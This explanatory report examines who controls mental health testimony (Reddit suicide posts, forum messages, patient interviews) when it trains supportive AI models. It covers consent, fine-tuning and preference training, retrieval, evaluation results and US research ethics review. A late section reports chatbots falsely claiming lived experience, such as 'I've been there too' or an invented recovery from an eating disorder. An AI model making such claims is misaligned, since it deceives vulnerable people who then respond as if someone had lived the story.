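# Who controls lived-experience testimony when it is used to train supportive AI models

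## What lived-experience testimony is and who has a stake in it

Lived-experience testimony is a first-person account of illness, distress, violence, discrimination or recovery. People give it in support forums, helpline chats, therapy messages and research interviews, and before courts and commissions. Health researchers value it as knowledge that outsiders lack. *How Lived Experience Expertise Shapes Research and Development in Digital Mental Health* (Muchamore, Karanikolas and Gooding, 2024) adopts the research funder Wellcome's definition of lived experience as a "unique form of knowledge, insight and expertise". AI developers now want this testimony too. Chatbots still struggle when a good answer depends on having lived through something, as *Aligning with Lived Experience* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out, and testimony from people with that experience may fill part of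 the gap. It is unsettled who may decide about that use, partly because so many people have a claim on a single message.

In a typical case, imagined here, a woman who has spent the night thinking about suicide writes about it under an invented username on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit board where people in crisis post and other members answer. She mentions the sister who sat with her the last time. A man replies, describing a night of his own and what got him through it, and asks her to write again tomorrow. A few other members upvote his reply. Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), in *LLUMI*, collected more than 310,000 such pairs of posts and comments from r/SuicideWatch, including the votes, and drew on them to build a system that drafts supportive replies and rewrites the drafts of human volunteers.

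### What happens to the words

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its predictions depend on numbers called weights, and the model that Kim and colleagues started from has about seven billion of them. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a body of example text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case mostly replies that r/SuicideWatch members had voted up. The woman's words and the man's changed a great many weights very slightly, and their effects are mixed with those of thousands of other messages, but no file inside the model holds her post.

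Retrieval does not change the model's weights. The developer keeps a store of texts, and software finds the ones most similar to an incoming question and gives them to the model with the question. Kim and colleagues also used this method. When a volunteer submits a draft, their system finds similar Reddit posts and shows the model improved versions of the comments beneath them. Retrieval allows much more control because whoever keeps the store can remove a text the same day, which nobody can do once a text has been used to train the weights.

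De-identification means removing or altering details so that a reader can no longer readily link a record to a person. *Evaluating Peer Online Forums to Support Health* (Lobban, Caton and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done for a study of British mental health forums. The researchers replaced usernames with numbers, redacted people and places by hand and by software, and paraphrased every quotation, since searching for a verbatim sentence online can lead to its author. They still treated the result as sensitive, because the more one person has written, the easier that person is to recognise. Paraphrasing also loses the original wording, which researchers need to study the language itself and developers need to make a model sound like a peer. In the woman's case, if someone deleted her username and her sister's name but left the story of the night intact, her sister would still recognise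 it at once.

### Why people testify, and on what promises

Most people who write on a peer forum want help, often sooner than a clinic can give it. *Who uses mental health support forums, and why?* (Glossop, Lindroos Čermáková and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Southport, the English area with the longest waits, patients waited 229 days on average for a first session of state-funded talking therapy in 2021–22. *Impacts of Using Peer Online Forums in Mental Health* (Lobban, Caton and colleagues, 2025), from the same research project, reports a survey of 791 users of seven British forums. Of these, 69 per cent had come to get help for themselves, 30 per cent to get help for someone else and 29 per cent to help others, with some overlap. Anonymity is much of the attraction. One member, who wrote on forums about thoughts too dark to tell friends, said, "I feel more at ease knowing that it's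 not going anywhere".

Forums vary considerably in what they promise members. ShareWell's *safety policy* requires support group members to keep one another's stories private. The Australian organisation in *I know all the things I should be doing …* has members accept that its site is a public place and advises them to use a pseudonym. Other Australian forums, studied in *Online Mental Health Forums and Rural Resilience*, require members to agree when they register that their data may be reused for research, provided it stays anonymous. The Indian forum in *What Youth Write About and Seek in an Anonymized Online Peer Support Forum* treats taking part as agreement.

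Researchers call it secondary use when someone uses testimony for a purpose other than the one the teller gave it for. Forum research is nearly always secondary use. As *How People With a Bipolar Disorder Diagnosis Talk About Personal Recovery* acknowledges, users generally post to share information or find support, not to contribute to science. Training a model goes further, and it is far from obvious that a member who accepted "research" also accepted a company's product. The posts that Chandra and colleagues used for training date from 2011 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

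A patient narrative, by contrast, comes from an interview that a researcher arranges, and the patient knows that strangers will see it. According to *Narratives of experience of mental health and illness on healthtalk.org*, Healthtalk, a British website that the charity DIPEx runs with the University of Oxford, publishes extracts from such interviews for other patients out of a belief in the value of peer support. Interviewees can read the transcript and strike out passages before they sign a form on how the interview may be used. Adults who signed the Health Experiences Research Group's 2012 form, *Future use of my interview*, agreed to teaching, research, broadcasting and publication, and assigned their copyright to the university. In return, they received a promise that nobody would use the interview for "advertising or purely commercial purposes", and that it would be taken down on request,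 although some copies might stay in circulation.

HEXI's *Ethical funding policy*, which governs related research, words the British undertaking more strictly, as one against "private profit or commercial gain". A firm that fine-tunes a chatbot for a health charity might be allowed under the version that includes the word "purely", but it would have more trouble with the policy's wording. Researchers in Japan have already used DIPEx interviews to adapt a language model to pick out patients' worries, in *Exploring a method for extracting concerns of multiple breast cancer patients*. They relied on the consent to data sharing that participants gave when they were recorded.

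People write to a therapist or a helpline counsellor as part of treatment, or to get through an evening, rather than to give an account to an audience. A therapist who reads their messages owes them confidentiality, with exceptions for serious danger, and few forums offer anything as strong. But the duty falls first on the clinician, while the company that runs the messaging service stores the text under its own terms, which may not match that duty.

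Survivors of violence or persecution often give testimony to courts, commissions of inquiry or archives. A court witness testifies, sometimes under summons, so that a judge or jury can decide a case. She may ask the court to protect her name, but she has little say over how later readers use a public transcript. Commissions of inquiry try to establish what happened beyond a single case, and offer survivors acknowledgement in exchange for their testimony. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission heard many victims in public, with broadcasters present, while Australia's royal commission into child sexual abuse in institutions heard thousands of survivors in private sessions, with an assurance of confidentiality. Archives collect testimony for future generations and commonly ask survivors to sign a broad release. The woman on r/SuicideWatch could describe the same night in any of these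 settings, but what she could later demand about the use of her account would depend on which one she chose.

### Who has a stake

She is the teller, the person who gave the testimony and whose experience it describes. She most obviously wants nobody to connect the post with her name or use it for a purpose she would reject. She might just as easily welcome the reuse. Forum members told Lobban and colleagues that helping others had restored their sense of worth, and one felt as a result that "there's still a point in me being here".

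The man who answered is a teller too, since he wrote about a night of his own, but developers treat his words with less care than hers. Chandra and colleagues had a commercial model, GPT-4.1, condense all the comments under each post into one "preferred" reply, which preserves no single peer's voice. Kim and colleagues used low-scoring comments as examples of what their model should avoid. They then asked paid online workers to rate replies from 1 to 5. For a sense of connection, the original human comments averaged 1.94 and the final model 4.06. The gap is large, but the workers were outsiders judging isolated texts. Their scores measure how a reply reads, not what it means to someone in crisis that a stranger who has been there stayed up to write it.

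Testimony often describes people who didn't write it, such as relatives, friends and fellow patients. On some forums they are the main subject. *The Provision of Social Support in an Online Support Forum for Caregivers* studied a board where 94 per cent of the 258 people who posted were current or former carers. *Ethical and Legal Considerations in the Collection and Analysis of Mental Health* (Rennick-Egglestone, Blackie and colleagues, 2026) describes how NEON, a British project, handled this when assembling 659 recovery stories. The team had promised narrators not to alter their texts, so it could not cut other people out. It kept stories that mentioned the actor Stephen Fry, who has published books about his own mental health, but excluded any that gave sensitive details about someone such as a named patient from the same ward.

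The community around these individuals also has a stake. Glossop and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of forum users never post. These silent users depend on others continuing to write, and Lobban and colleagues warn that members who dislike what happens to their data may feel unsafe and leave. The community also has an interest in how a model portrays people like its members. Survivor activists have long objected, with reason, to organisations that collect their stories but keep control of the decisions. Piers Gooding and Timothy Kariotis surveyed 132 studies of data-driven mental health tools in 2021, and only four appeared to involve service users in any substantive way, according to *Elevating the Perspective of People with Lived Experience of Extreme Distress*, part of a longer report on Gooding's website.

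The holder is the organisation that stores the testimony and can grant access to it. Reddit's interest is openly commercial. In a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it described users' posts as important for training AI. The news site 404 Media took its headline, "We Are in the Early Stages of Monetizing Our User Base", from the same filing. Charities and health services hold testimony for other reasons, but they also worry about user numbers. When Lobban and colleagues suggested that one forum make research consent optional, the hosts refused because they feared fewer people would join. The project's own panel of forum users, moderators and public advisers expected a real choice to build trust and bring people in, but nobody has tested either prediction.

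Developers want such text because it is plentiful and the votes are free, whereas clinicians' judgments are expensive. Their motive is not always profit. Kim and colleagues, who are university researchers, wanted a model small enough for a support organisation to run on its own machines, so that messages from people in distress would not have to pass through an outside company.

The people who will use the model also have a stake. Chandra and colleagues cite research in which almost 35 per cent of posts on health-related Reddit boards got no answer. A forum user told Lobban's team that someone who feels low and gets no reply may take it as further evidence of being worthless. Chandra and colleagues also cite OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Many of the model's likely users also give testimony themselves. *Like a Therapist, But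 Not* (2026) draws on 5,126 posts about using AI for mental health support, all from Reddit communities for people with particular conditions. In the literature that Muchamore and colleagues reviewed, users fairly consistently say they want technology to add to human contact without replacing it, protect their privacy and leave them a choice.

Suppose that a year later the woman is well, is applying for jobs, and wants the post gone. The man wants the thread to stay up because people still thank him for it. Her sister wishes the post had never appeared. Reddit earns more from a full archive, the developer has finished training, and somebody using the model tonight may get a kinder answer because of what she wrote. Her post is one of 310,000, so honouring her wish would barely affect the model's quality for its users. If half the forum made the same request, quality could fall considerably.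 Her withdrawal would also do little for the community, whose ways of speaking would stay in the model. A rule that settles the individual's claim can therefore leave the community's claim unresolved.

### What "control" can mean

Four separate powers go by the name of control, and a person may hold one without the others.

Permission is the power to say yes or no to a use beforehand. Lobban and colleagues regard consent as invalid if members must give it to join. Insisting on a free choice left them with less data. On one forum that let members decline and still take part, the researchers could use 53 per cent of the data. Where hosts emailed members to ask, about 4.8 per cent agreed, but some of the rest will never have seen the email, so this figure doesn't measure refusal. On Kooth, an online support platform, the existing permission was in a clause about improving services. That clause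 may have been enough in law, but Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues report that researchers there had the provider add a separate request.

Setting conditions means agreeing to some uses and ruling out others, as the Healthtalk form does with advertising. Often the holder sets the conditions and the teller has no say in them. Reddit, for instance, forbids companies that license its data to use deleted posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). The woman therefore has some control over what licensees use, because she can delete her posts, but only if Reddit enforces the rule.

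Stopping a use is harder because it comes after the fact. *Impact of receiving recorded mental health recovery narratives on quality of life* records that NEON's narrators can withdraw consent while the collection is in use. A forum member can usually delete a post, but Lobban and colleagues note that members lose this ability once somebody has copied the post into a database. The surest time to stop a use is before it begins. The report on Gooding's website gives an example from David Crepaz-Keay of the UK's Mental Health Foundation. The foundation indefinitely halted an app it was developing after service user advisers raised serious concerns, including that companies and government agencies might obtain people's data.

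The fourth power is a share in the benefit, which may be money, credit, a better-run forum or free use of the finished model. Kim and colleagues paid their raters and obtained their informed consent. In their ethics statement, they mention removing identifying details and deciding not to release the raw data, but not paying the people who wrote the posts or getting their consent. A support community could still benefit if it ran the resulting model itself, but it would have had no say in how the model was made.

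The woman on r/SuicideWatch can delete her posts, though it is uncertain how far the deletion reaches. Whatever permission she gave, she gave by accepting Reddit's terms. Reddit sets the conditions and collects the licence fees. Her sister, who never opened an account, cannot delete the posts.

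## How testimony changes what a model says

The effect of the woman's deletion depends on what the developer did with her post. Developers can fine-tune a model on posts and replies, train it on pairs of better and worse replies (preference training), store the texts for retrieval, use them to test a finished system, or condense them into written instructions. Only the first two methods change the model's weights. Kim and colleagues used all of these methods in some form to build LLUMI, so a reader can follow her post and the man's reply through most of the process.

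### Fine-tuning on posts and replies

In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a message and a reply for the model to imitate. Kim and colleagues started with their 310,000 pairs from r/SuicideWatch, discarded replies shorter than 20 characters and comments people had left on their own posts, and scored the rest by upvotes minus downvotes. From each post they kept the top three comments with a score of at least 2, so the man's reply needed only a few upvotes to be included. This left 42,503 examples.

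The starting model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. During training, software gives the model the woman's post and an instruction to write a supportive Reddit comment, then compares its predictions with the man's reply, one fragment at a time. The penalty for each fragment is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If he wrote "I sat up all night too" and the model gave "too" a probability of 0.02, the penalty is 3.9. An adjustment to the weights that raises the probability to 0.05 lowers the penalty to 3.0. Thousands of such adjustments make the model more likely to produce the phrases, advice and confessions that are common in well-liked replies.

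The team used low-rank adaptation, which freezes Mistral's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones that a developer can store separately. The developer could remove the whole forum's influence by deleting the added weights, but couldn't remove the man's alone this way, because his reply and 42,502 others all shaped the same weights. To remove only his, the developer would have to train again without his reply or try one of the unlearning methods, which aim to remove single examples from finished weights.

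### From votes to preference pairs

A preference pair is two replies to the same message, one marked as better. Kim and colleagues took the better reply, called "chosen", from the top 2 per cent of comments by score, and the "rejected" one from the bottom 15 per cent. Both had to come from the same discussion, and their scores had to differ by at least 15 points. This favours busy threads, since a post with three comments and a handful of votes cannot produce such a gap. The team also made pairs with a top human comment as the chosen reply and the fine-tuned model's reply as the rejected one. Altogether they had 4,390 pairs. They acknowledge that votes are an imperfect guide, because members may upvote what is visible, well written or pleasing to bystanders rather than what helps the person in distress.

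Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these pairs to adjust the weights. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to score replies, a step that DPO makes unnecessary, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss. For one pair it is:

L = −log σ( β × [ (log πθ(c|x) − log πref(c|x)) − (log πθ(r|x) − log πref(r|x)) ] )

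Here x is the post, c the chosen reply and r the rejected one. πθ(c|x) is the probability that the model in training would answer the post with exactly the chosen reply, where θ is the set of weights that training can adjust. πref(c|x) is the same probability from the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. All logarithms are natural. The first inner bracket measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen reply above its starting point, and the second does the same for the rejected reply, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β sets how much a given shift counts. Kim and colleagues chose 0.05, half the default in the sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With a smaller β, the model has to move further from its starting point to reach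 the same loss.

An invented pair shows the arithmetic. The chosen reply is the man's account of his own night, and the rejected one is a brush-off about how everybody feels low sometimes. Before preference training, their log-probabilities are −120 and −95, so the brush-off is the likelier of the two, as stock phrases often are. Nothing has shifted yet, both inner brackets are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. After some training the log-probabilities are −112 and −99:

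- The chosen reply has shifted by −112 − (−120) = +8.
- The rejected reply has shifted by −99 − (−95) = −4.
- The difference is 12, and 0.05 × 12 = 0.6.
- σ(0.6) = 0.646, and −log 0.646 = 0.437.

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.437. If the two replies had shifted equally far in the wrong directions, it would have risen to 1.037. The loss fell even though the model still gives the brush-off the higher probability, because DPO measures movement from the starting point, not which reply is more probable. Kim and colleagues also added the ordinary imitation penalty for the chosen reply, so the model is trained to copy the man's words as well as to favour them over the brush-off. If his reply has 40 fragments and the software averages over them, this penalty adds 112 ÷ 40 = 2.8 to the loss.

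Withdrawal at this stage affects other people too. If the man withdraws his reply before training, the pair can't be used, so the other member's comment also leaves the training data. After training, nobody can remove either one from the model's weights.

Kim and colleagues then ran a second round of DPO, using ratings from paid online workers instead of the forum members' votes used in the first. The workers rated 840 replies, some by Reddit members, some by OpenAI's small commercial model GPT-5-nano and some by LLUMI after its first round. For each post, the team compared the replies two at a time and marked the one with the higher average rating as chosen, which produced 675 pairs. The workers gave the Reddit comments the lowest average on every question, so most pairs that included a member's comment presumably had it as the rejected reply, and training on them largely pushed the model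 away from what members had written.

### Whether the forum made the model kinder

Across both rounds, 210 workers judged 1,680 replies, giving each a mark from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on five statements. These are the averages from the first phase:

| The reply … | Reddit comment | GPT-5-nano | LLUMI, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| is clear and easy to read | 3.68 | 4.62 | 4.50 |
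| shows empathy | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
| builds a sense of connection | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| offers practical guidance | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| avoids harmful suggestions | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |

Kim and colleagues report that after the second round, LLUMI scored 109 per cent higher than Reddit comments on connection, up from 48 per cent. The gap widened mostly because the comments scored lower on a new set of posts. Their average fell from 2.69 to 1.94, while LLUMI's rose from 3.98 to 4.06. LLUMI's overall average was within about 1 per cent of GPT-5-nano's, a good result for such a small model.

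The team's linguistic measurements were less favorable to LLUMI and suggest that the workers did not like it for sounding like a member of r/SuicideWatch. LLUMI matched the poster's style and topic slightly better than the Reddit comments did. But its final replies averaged 331 words, compared with 215 for the comments, although its instructions asked for concise support. They were also much more formal, scoring 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for the comments. LLUMI's replies repeated more words, expressed less hope (0.66 against 0.79) and scored as more analytical and less personal. The automatic empathy scores were nearly the same (0.992 against 0.986).

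Kim and colleagues also tried LLUMI on CounselBench, a set of 100 counselling questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. LLUMI scored 4.74 out of 5 overall, ahead of GPT-4 at 4.57 and behind a Llama model ten times its size at 5.00. It did worst of the four models on avoiding unsolicited medical advice. None of these comparisons includes Mistral before this training, so they cannot show how much of LLUMI's performance came from the forum.

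In *From Reddit to Generative AI*, Kursuncu, Padhi and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 before and after fine-tuning them on posts from r/Anxiety. They collected 544,377 posts and about 1.5 million comments, and kept 26,450 posts that had at least one comment with a score above 4. They used 21,000 of these posts for fine-tuning and 5,000 for testing. Fine-tuning lowered the school grade needed to follow the replies from 8.7 to 6.1 for GPT-3.5 and from 10.3 to 9.6 for Llama 2. Llama 2's replies also became more likely to include questions about the person's situation.

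Much else got worse. GPT-3.5's score for insults tripled and its score for profanity rose by 350 per cent, though both stayed low in absolute terms. Its gender bias score more than doubled. Its score for reflection, which means restating what someone has said in a way that shows understanding, fell from 0.24 to 0.07. Evaluators with experience in clinical mental health settings then judged 350 replies from each version, with a third evaluator settling disagreements. The table gives the percentage of replies that they judged to have each quality:

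| Quality | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 94.1 | 70.4 | 100.0 | 89.5 |
| Sympathetic | 42.7 | 10.1 | 25.6 | 11.4 |
| Practical and relevant | 85.7 | 52.2 | 92.3 | 68.6 |
| Free of toxic language | 100.0 | 95.9 | 100.0 | 98.1 |

The first two evaluators agreed on only about half of the replies when judging practicality and relevance, so those figures are shaky. They agreed on roughly 70 per cent for empathy and sympathy. Both models were old even in 2025, and current ones may do better. Kursuncu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning undid part of the models' earlier safety training. Another likely reason is that a blunt two-line reply may be a comfort when it comes from a peer who has had panic attacks for ten years, but not when it comes from software.

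The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared a trained model with human comments, and used outsiders' ratings to train it further. Kursuncu and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning, and had people with clinical experience judge the replies. Only the r/Anxiety study isolates the effect of forum text on a model, and it found that the text made the model less warm. There is therefore little evidence that peers' testimony by itself makes a model more supportive, and developers who justify taking it on that basis should have to show a before-and-after comparison.

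### Training and retrieval compared

Kim and colleagues' other model, the improvement model, revises a volunteer's draft. To make its training examples, the researchers chose posts with more than ten comments, sampled up to three comments from each post, and had GPT-5-nano rewrite those comments to sound more supportive. They then fine-tuned Mistral to turn each original comment into its rewrite. For retrieval, software converts every stored post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and picks the posts whose numbers are closest to those of the post the volunteer is answering.

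Workers preferred the improvement model's version to the original comment in 82 per cent of 211 comparisons. But their average ratings for whether the revision kept the original's content (2.89) and voice (2.67) were both on the "disagree" side of the scale. A volunteer who used the tool would often send a message that strangers prefer but that no longer sounds like the volunteer.

Deleting the woman's post from the store would not be enough with LLUMI, because the team also trained the improvement model on posts and comments from the same forum. Deletion would fully meet her request only if the system relied on retrieval alone and its model had never been trained on her post.

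Retrieval also benefits tellers because the system can show where a story came from. It can name the source, display the teller's own words and check what the teller agreed to. A trained model mixes everyone's words and cannot reliably identify whose experience lies behind a sentence. But with retrieval, somebody must maintain and protect a live archive of painful personal accounts for as long as the system runs, and the model may pass on a recognisable detail to a stranger. A developer who trains a model can delete the source texts afterwards, although models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Retrieval helps only when the archive holds something relevant, while training changes the model's manner in every answer. Kim and colleagues did not test their improvement model without the retrieved examples, so it is unclear how much the examples added.

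Retrieval is clearly better for people who want to be able to withdraw their testimony or be credited for it. If their main fear is exposure, the choice is closer and depends mostly on who holds the stored testimony.

Kim and colleagues wanted to keep messages from people in distress away from outside companies, yet they gave forum posts and comments to GPT-5-nano, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so that it could rewrite the comments. Their university's ethics board approved the study, and the workers who rated replies could stop at any time without penalty. The team treated the r/SuicideWatch posts as publicly available, but whether that is enough to justify using them is a question for research ethics. They warn against copying their method carelessly, because votes from a community that upvotes cruel replies would train a model to be cruel. They present LLUMI as a writing aid for human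 helpers, who decide what to post, and not as a counsellor.

### Testing and written guidance

An evaluation set is a collection of messages that developers use to test a system, such as the 5,000 posts that Kursuncu and colleagues held back. Answering a test post does not change a model's weights, but the scores influence which version the developer keeps. Removing a post and rerunning the test is easy, but it does not undo decisions based on the old scores. Test material can also become training material. The ratings that Kim and colleagues used to evaluate LLUMI's first round became the preference pairs for its second.

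Developers can also write instructions based on what people have said about good support. Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Voice*, did this for RecoveryTeller, a chatbot for people with eating disorders. From studies of programmes in which recovered people mentor others, they took two tasks for the chatbot: telling a recovery story and offering guidance short of treatment. They also took rules, such as never mentioning body measurements and never comparing a user's progress with anyone else's. They put all of this in the prompt and left the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4, unchanged. Anyone with access can quickly rewrite a prompt, but an individual teller has no identifiable contribution to withdraw, because nobody can trace a rule like this to one person's story.

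What a model says depends a lot on who writes its instructions. In a tool for answering people who are thinking about suicide, Kim and colleagues told both GPT-5-nano and their improvement model not to suggest any hotline or crisis service. They wanted replies that sounded like a genuine Reddit user. Some forum members might agree with that rule and some clinicians would be appalled by it, but the ratings of the improvement model did not include a question about safety.

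Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, asked people who give and receive peer support what they would want instead. They worked with Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, an organisation whose staff have lived with mental illness or addiction. Sixteen of its peer specialists and ten people who use its services took part in separate sessions, mostly small online workshops of about an hour. The researchers showed them unfinished comic strips about a system that recommends services, and asked what could go well, what could go wrong and what would help. The comics made the subject accessible to people who read little or had hardly used a computer.

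Participants liked the idea of help with paperwork and finding services. They also complained that models use clinical terms such as "patients" and "compliance", and give advice that poor people cannot follow. One specialist pointed out that a suggestion to get eight hours' sleep is useless to someone who does not know where they will sleep that night. In a crisis, participants wanted the first question to be whether the person is safe, and they warned that automatically calling the police can put that person in danger.

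In one proposal, experienced peer specialists would write a library of prompts with step-by-step practices, and developers would combine it with recovery literature and a curated set of real peer-support conversations. Managers would keep a local list of services up to date and record who entered what. Specialists and service users would test the system before launch and audit it regularly afterwards. Staff would log the questions and obstacles that came up so that developers could correct the system.

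The curated conversations would also be testimony. Participants were firm that people should consent separately to each type of information and be able to refuse the system altogether. One service user was comfortable with short storage but thought more than a year was too long. A retrieval store could keep to a one-year limit, but fine-tuning on the same conversations would make the limit almost meaningless. The proposals remain untested, since participants did not try a working system. Their organisation had already committed to exploring the technology, so the workshops came too late to ask whether it should.

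### Models that claim experiences they never had

The man was telling the truth when he wrote that he had been through such a night, but a model trained on thousands of replies like his may produce the same sentence falsely. Nothing in the training corrects this, because neither the fine-tuning loss nor the preference loss measures whether a statement is true of the speaker. The fine-tuning loss depends only on how well the model predicts the next fragment of text, and in peer support the fragments after "I" are very often about the writer's own past. Preference training makes such sentences more likely still if members vote for them. Kim and colleagues' five rating statements don't cover whether a statement is true of the speaker either, and a false "I've been there" could easily raise the rating for connection.

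Models can also claim lived experience without any fine-tuning on testimony, when told to act like a peer. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, gave three models posts by people caring for relatives with dementia and compared the replies with those of human carers. Meta's Llama 3.1 sometimes wrote "I've been in similar situations" or "I've been there too". Some replies used the vaguer "many caregivers have shared with me", which implies conversations that never took place. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generally avoided such claims and wrote about what many carers feel. Google's MedGemma was the most restrained. The researchers do not report how often the false claims occurred.

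The models imitated peers poorly. First-person words such as "I" and "me" made up 4.2 per cent of the human carers' text, 1.7 per cent of Llama's and 0.2 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. Human carers explained what they had asked when choosing a care home, or how a parent had got round a safety measure on the stove. The models named the same worries and recommended seeing a professional, so a reader could get a claim of experience without any of the knowledge that experience brings.

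Choi and colleagues measured how a chatbot's claim to lived experience affects people. One chatbot, RecoveryTeller, said it had recovered from an eating disorder. Another, WellnessBot, gave similar guidance without a personal story. Twenty-six women with eating disorders used each for ten days, in random order and with a break between them. Although the researchers had told them beforehand that RecoveryTeller's experiences were simulated, eighteen women still felt a stronger bond with it, while two felt a stronger bond with WellnessBot. Sixteen found RecoveryTeller more emotionally supportive, and eight found WellnessBot more supportive. Trust hardly differed, with seven women trusting RecoveryTeller more, five trusting WellnessBot more, and fourteen seeing no difference. Overall, thirteen preferred WellnessBot and nine preferred RecoveryTeller.

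Several women said that the invented recovery gave them hope for their own. One felt worse because the chatbot had recovered and she had not. Another wrote that she often wanted to die, especially at dawn, and asked whether RecoveryTeller had ever felt that way. It answered that it had, and that music and writing had healed it. The study had 26 participants and measured their symptoms only before they used the chatbots, so it cannot show whether the claims helped or harmed anyone's recovery. It does show that a warning at the start is not enough to stop people responding to the story as if somebody had lived it.

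Many of the women also believed that real people were behind the chatbot. One assumed that its makers had collected data from people who had recovered, and this made her feel less alone. Choi and colleagues had in fact rewritten the prompt of an earlier chatbot, without collecting any such data. GPT-4's training data very probably did include recovery stories from the web, but the people who wrote them will never know they were used. Goel and colleagues propose that a system should instead help carers find real stories, shared with the tellers' consent and clearly sourced, and refer carers to a human peer when only someone with similar experience can help.

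## Consent and research ethics when testimony is reused

Goel and colleagues' proposal relies on informed consent, which comes from medical research, where patients learn what an experiment involves before deciding whether to take part. Columbia University's *General requirements for informed consent (45 CFR 46.116)* sets out the American rules. Investigators must give people enough time to consider, put as little pressure on them as possible and use language they understand. They must also explain the study's purpose and risks, and tell people that they can stop taking part.

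Reusing testimony makes every part of informed consent harder. If the woman on r/SuicideWatch had posted in 2016, no researcher could have told her about a system like LLUMI, because none existed. Unlike an interview participant, who can leave partway through, she cannot withdraw from a model already trained on her post. Her consent would also cover only herself, although the post describes what her sister did that night.

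Specific consent covers one named study. It gives people who provide testimony the clearest idea of what they are agreeing to, but a developer who wants to train a second model has to find them and ask again.

Broad consent covers a range of future studies. Researchers used broad consent forms for many years before US regulators created formal rules for them, according to an advisory committee to HHS, the US health department. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019) lets broad consent replace ordinary consent only for storing, maintaining or reusing identifiable material. This can include material that people first gave for reasons other than research, which would include forum posts. The form must normally warn people that they won't hear about each study and might have refused some of them. It must also describe the types of research well enough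 that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. Many older agreements would fail that standard. For example, few people who agreed in 2016 to "research on online support" can have expected it to include a program that drafts messages to strangers in crisis.

Under dynamic consent, the holder of a testimony tells the person who gave it about each new use, and she can change her answer. In principle this suits testimony best, but the holder has to stay in touch for years with people who often joined because they wanted to be anonymous. Since she cannot withdraw her account from a finished model, the holder would also have to announce a deadline for withdrawing before each training run and leave withdrawn accounts out of the next one.

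### How a study of suicide posts passes review

The Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with people, gives a university's ethics board wide latitude to approve a study like LLUMI even if no one asks the members of r/SuicideWatch for consent.

A review board first has to decide whether a study involves a human subject. The University of South Alabama's *Common Rule Revisions* (2019) defines a human subject as a living individual whom the researcher interacts with, or about whom the researcher uses identifiable private information. Downloading a post involves no interaction. The board may also reason that a post anyone can read is not private, and that an invented username identifies nobody. The woman who wrote the post is then not a research subject. The paid workers who rated LLUMI's replies are subjects because the researchers dealt with them directly, so they gave consent, unlike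 her. The definition also excludes the dead, who probably include some of the people who posted on a forum like this one.

If the board decides instead that her post is both identifiable and private, the study can still be exempt from the consent requirement. The University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)* lists alternative conditions, any one of which is enough. One is that the information is publicly available. Another is that the researcher records it so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, does not contact the people concerned and does not try to re-identify them. Neither condition depends on how painful the material is. A researcher who relies on the second would lose the exemption by writing to the woman to ask whether she minded.

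There is a reasonable case for these rules. Nobody could reach everyone who wrote the 310,000 posts, and a message from a university might frighten someone who thought she was anonymous. Large collections of public posts can also show things that a few interviews would miss. For example, *Online support*, by Demos and The King's Fund, examined a million posts from forums related to mental health. A stricter rule would mainly affect universities, because the Common Rule governs research that federal agencies fund or carry out. A company that uses its own money to build a chatbot from the same posts usually doesn't need approval from a review board.

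But researchers often overestimate how far a post's being public justifies reusing it. Lobban and colleagues cite the objection that people who expect strangers to read a post have not agreed to let someone take it out of context and use it for something else. Lobban's team drew on guidelines for online research from the Association of Internet Researchers and the British Psychological Society, which both ask researchers to consider what the people who posted expected, as well as whether the page is open. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* warns that researchers' presumptions can differ from those expectations. The deletions described in its title suggest that people want more protection than a false name gives them.

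Official bodies don't agree on what identifies a person either. A British advisory group on confidential patient information told Lobban's team that none of the forum posts in its study counted as identifiable health data, even those from a health service forum that linked usernames to patient records. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, treats usernames as online identifiers, and the team followed this stricter view.

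Spoken testimony can avoid ethics review if it counts as oral history. Since its 2017 revision, the Common Rule has not treated oral history, journalism or biography as research when they focus directly on the person they are about. Academe Blog's *United States of America Frees Oral History* (2017) welcomed the change as "a great victory for freedom of speech and for historical research". The exclusion makes sense for a historian who interviews a survivor about her life, but it fits a training set badly, because a developer pools hundreds of accounts for what they have in common, not to learn about any one person. Simmons University (2019) relays federal guidance that some related activities still need review, and a review board could reasonably include model training among them. If the interviews are on an open website, however, the exemption for public information would probably apply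 anyway.

### What asking cost one British project

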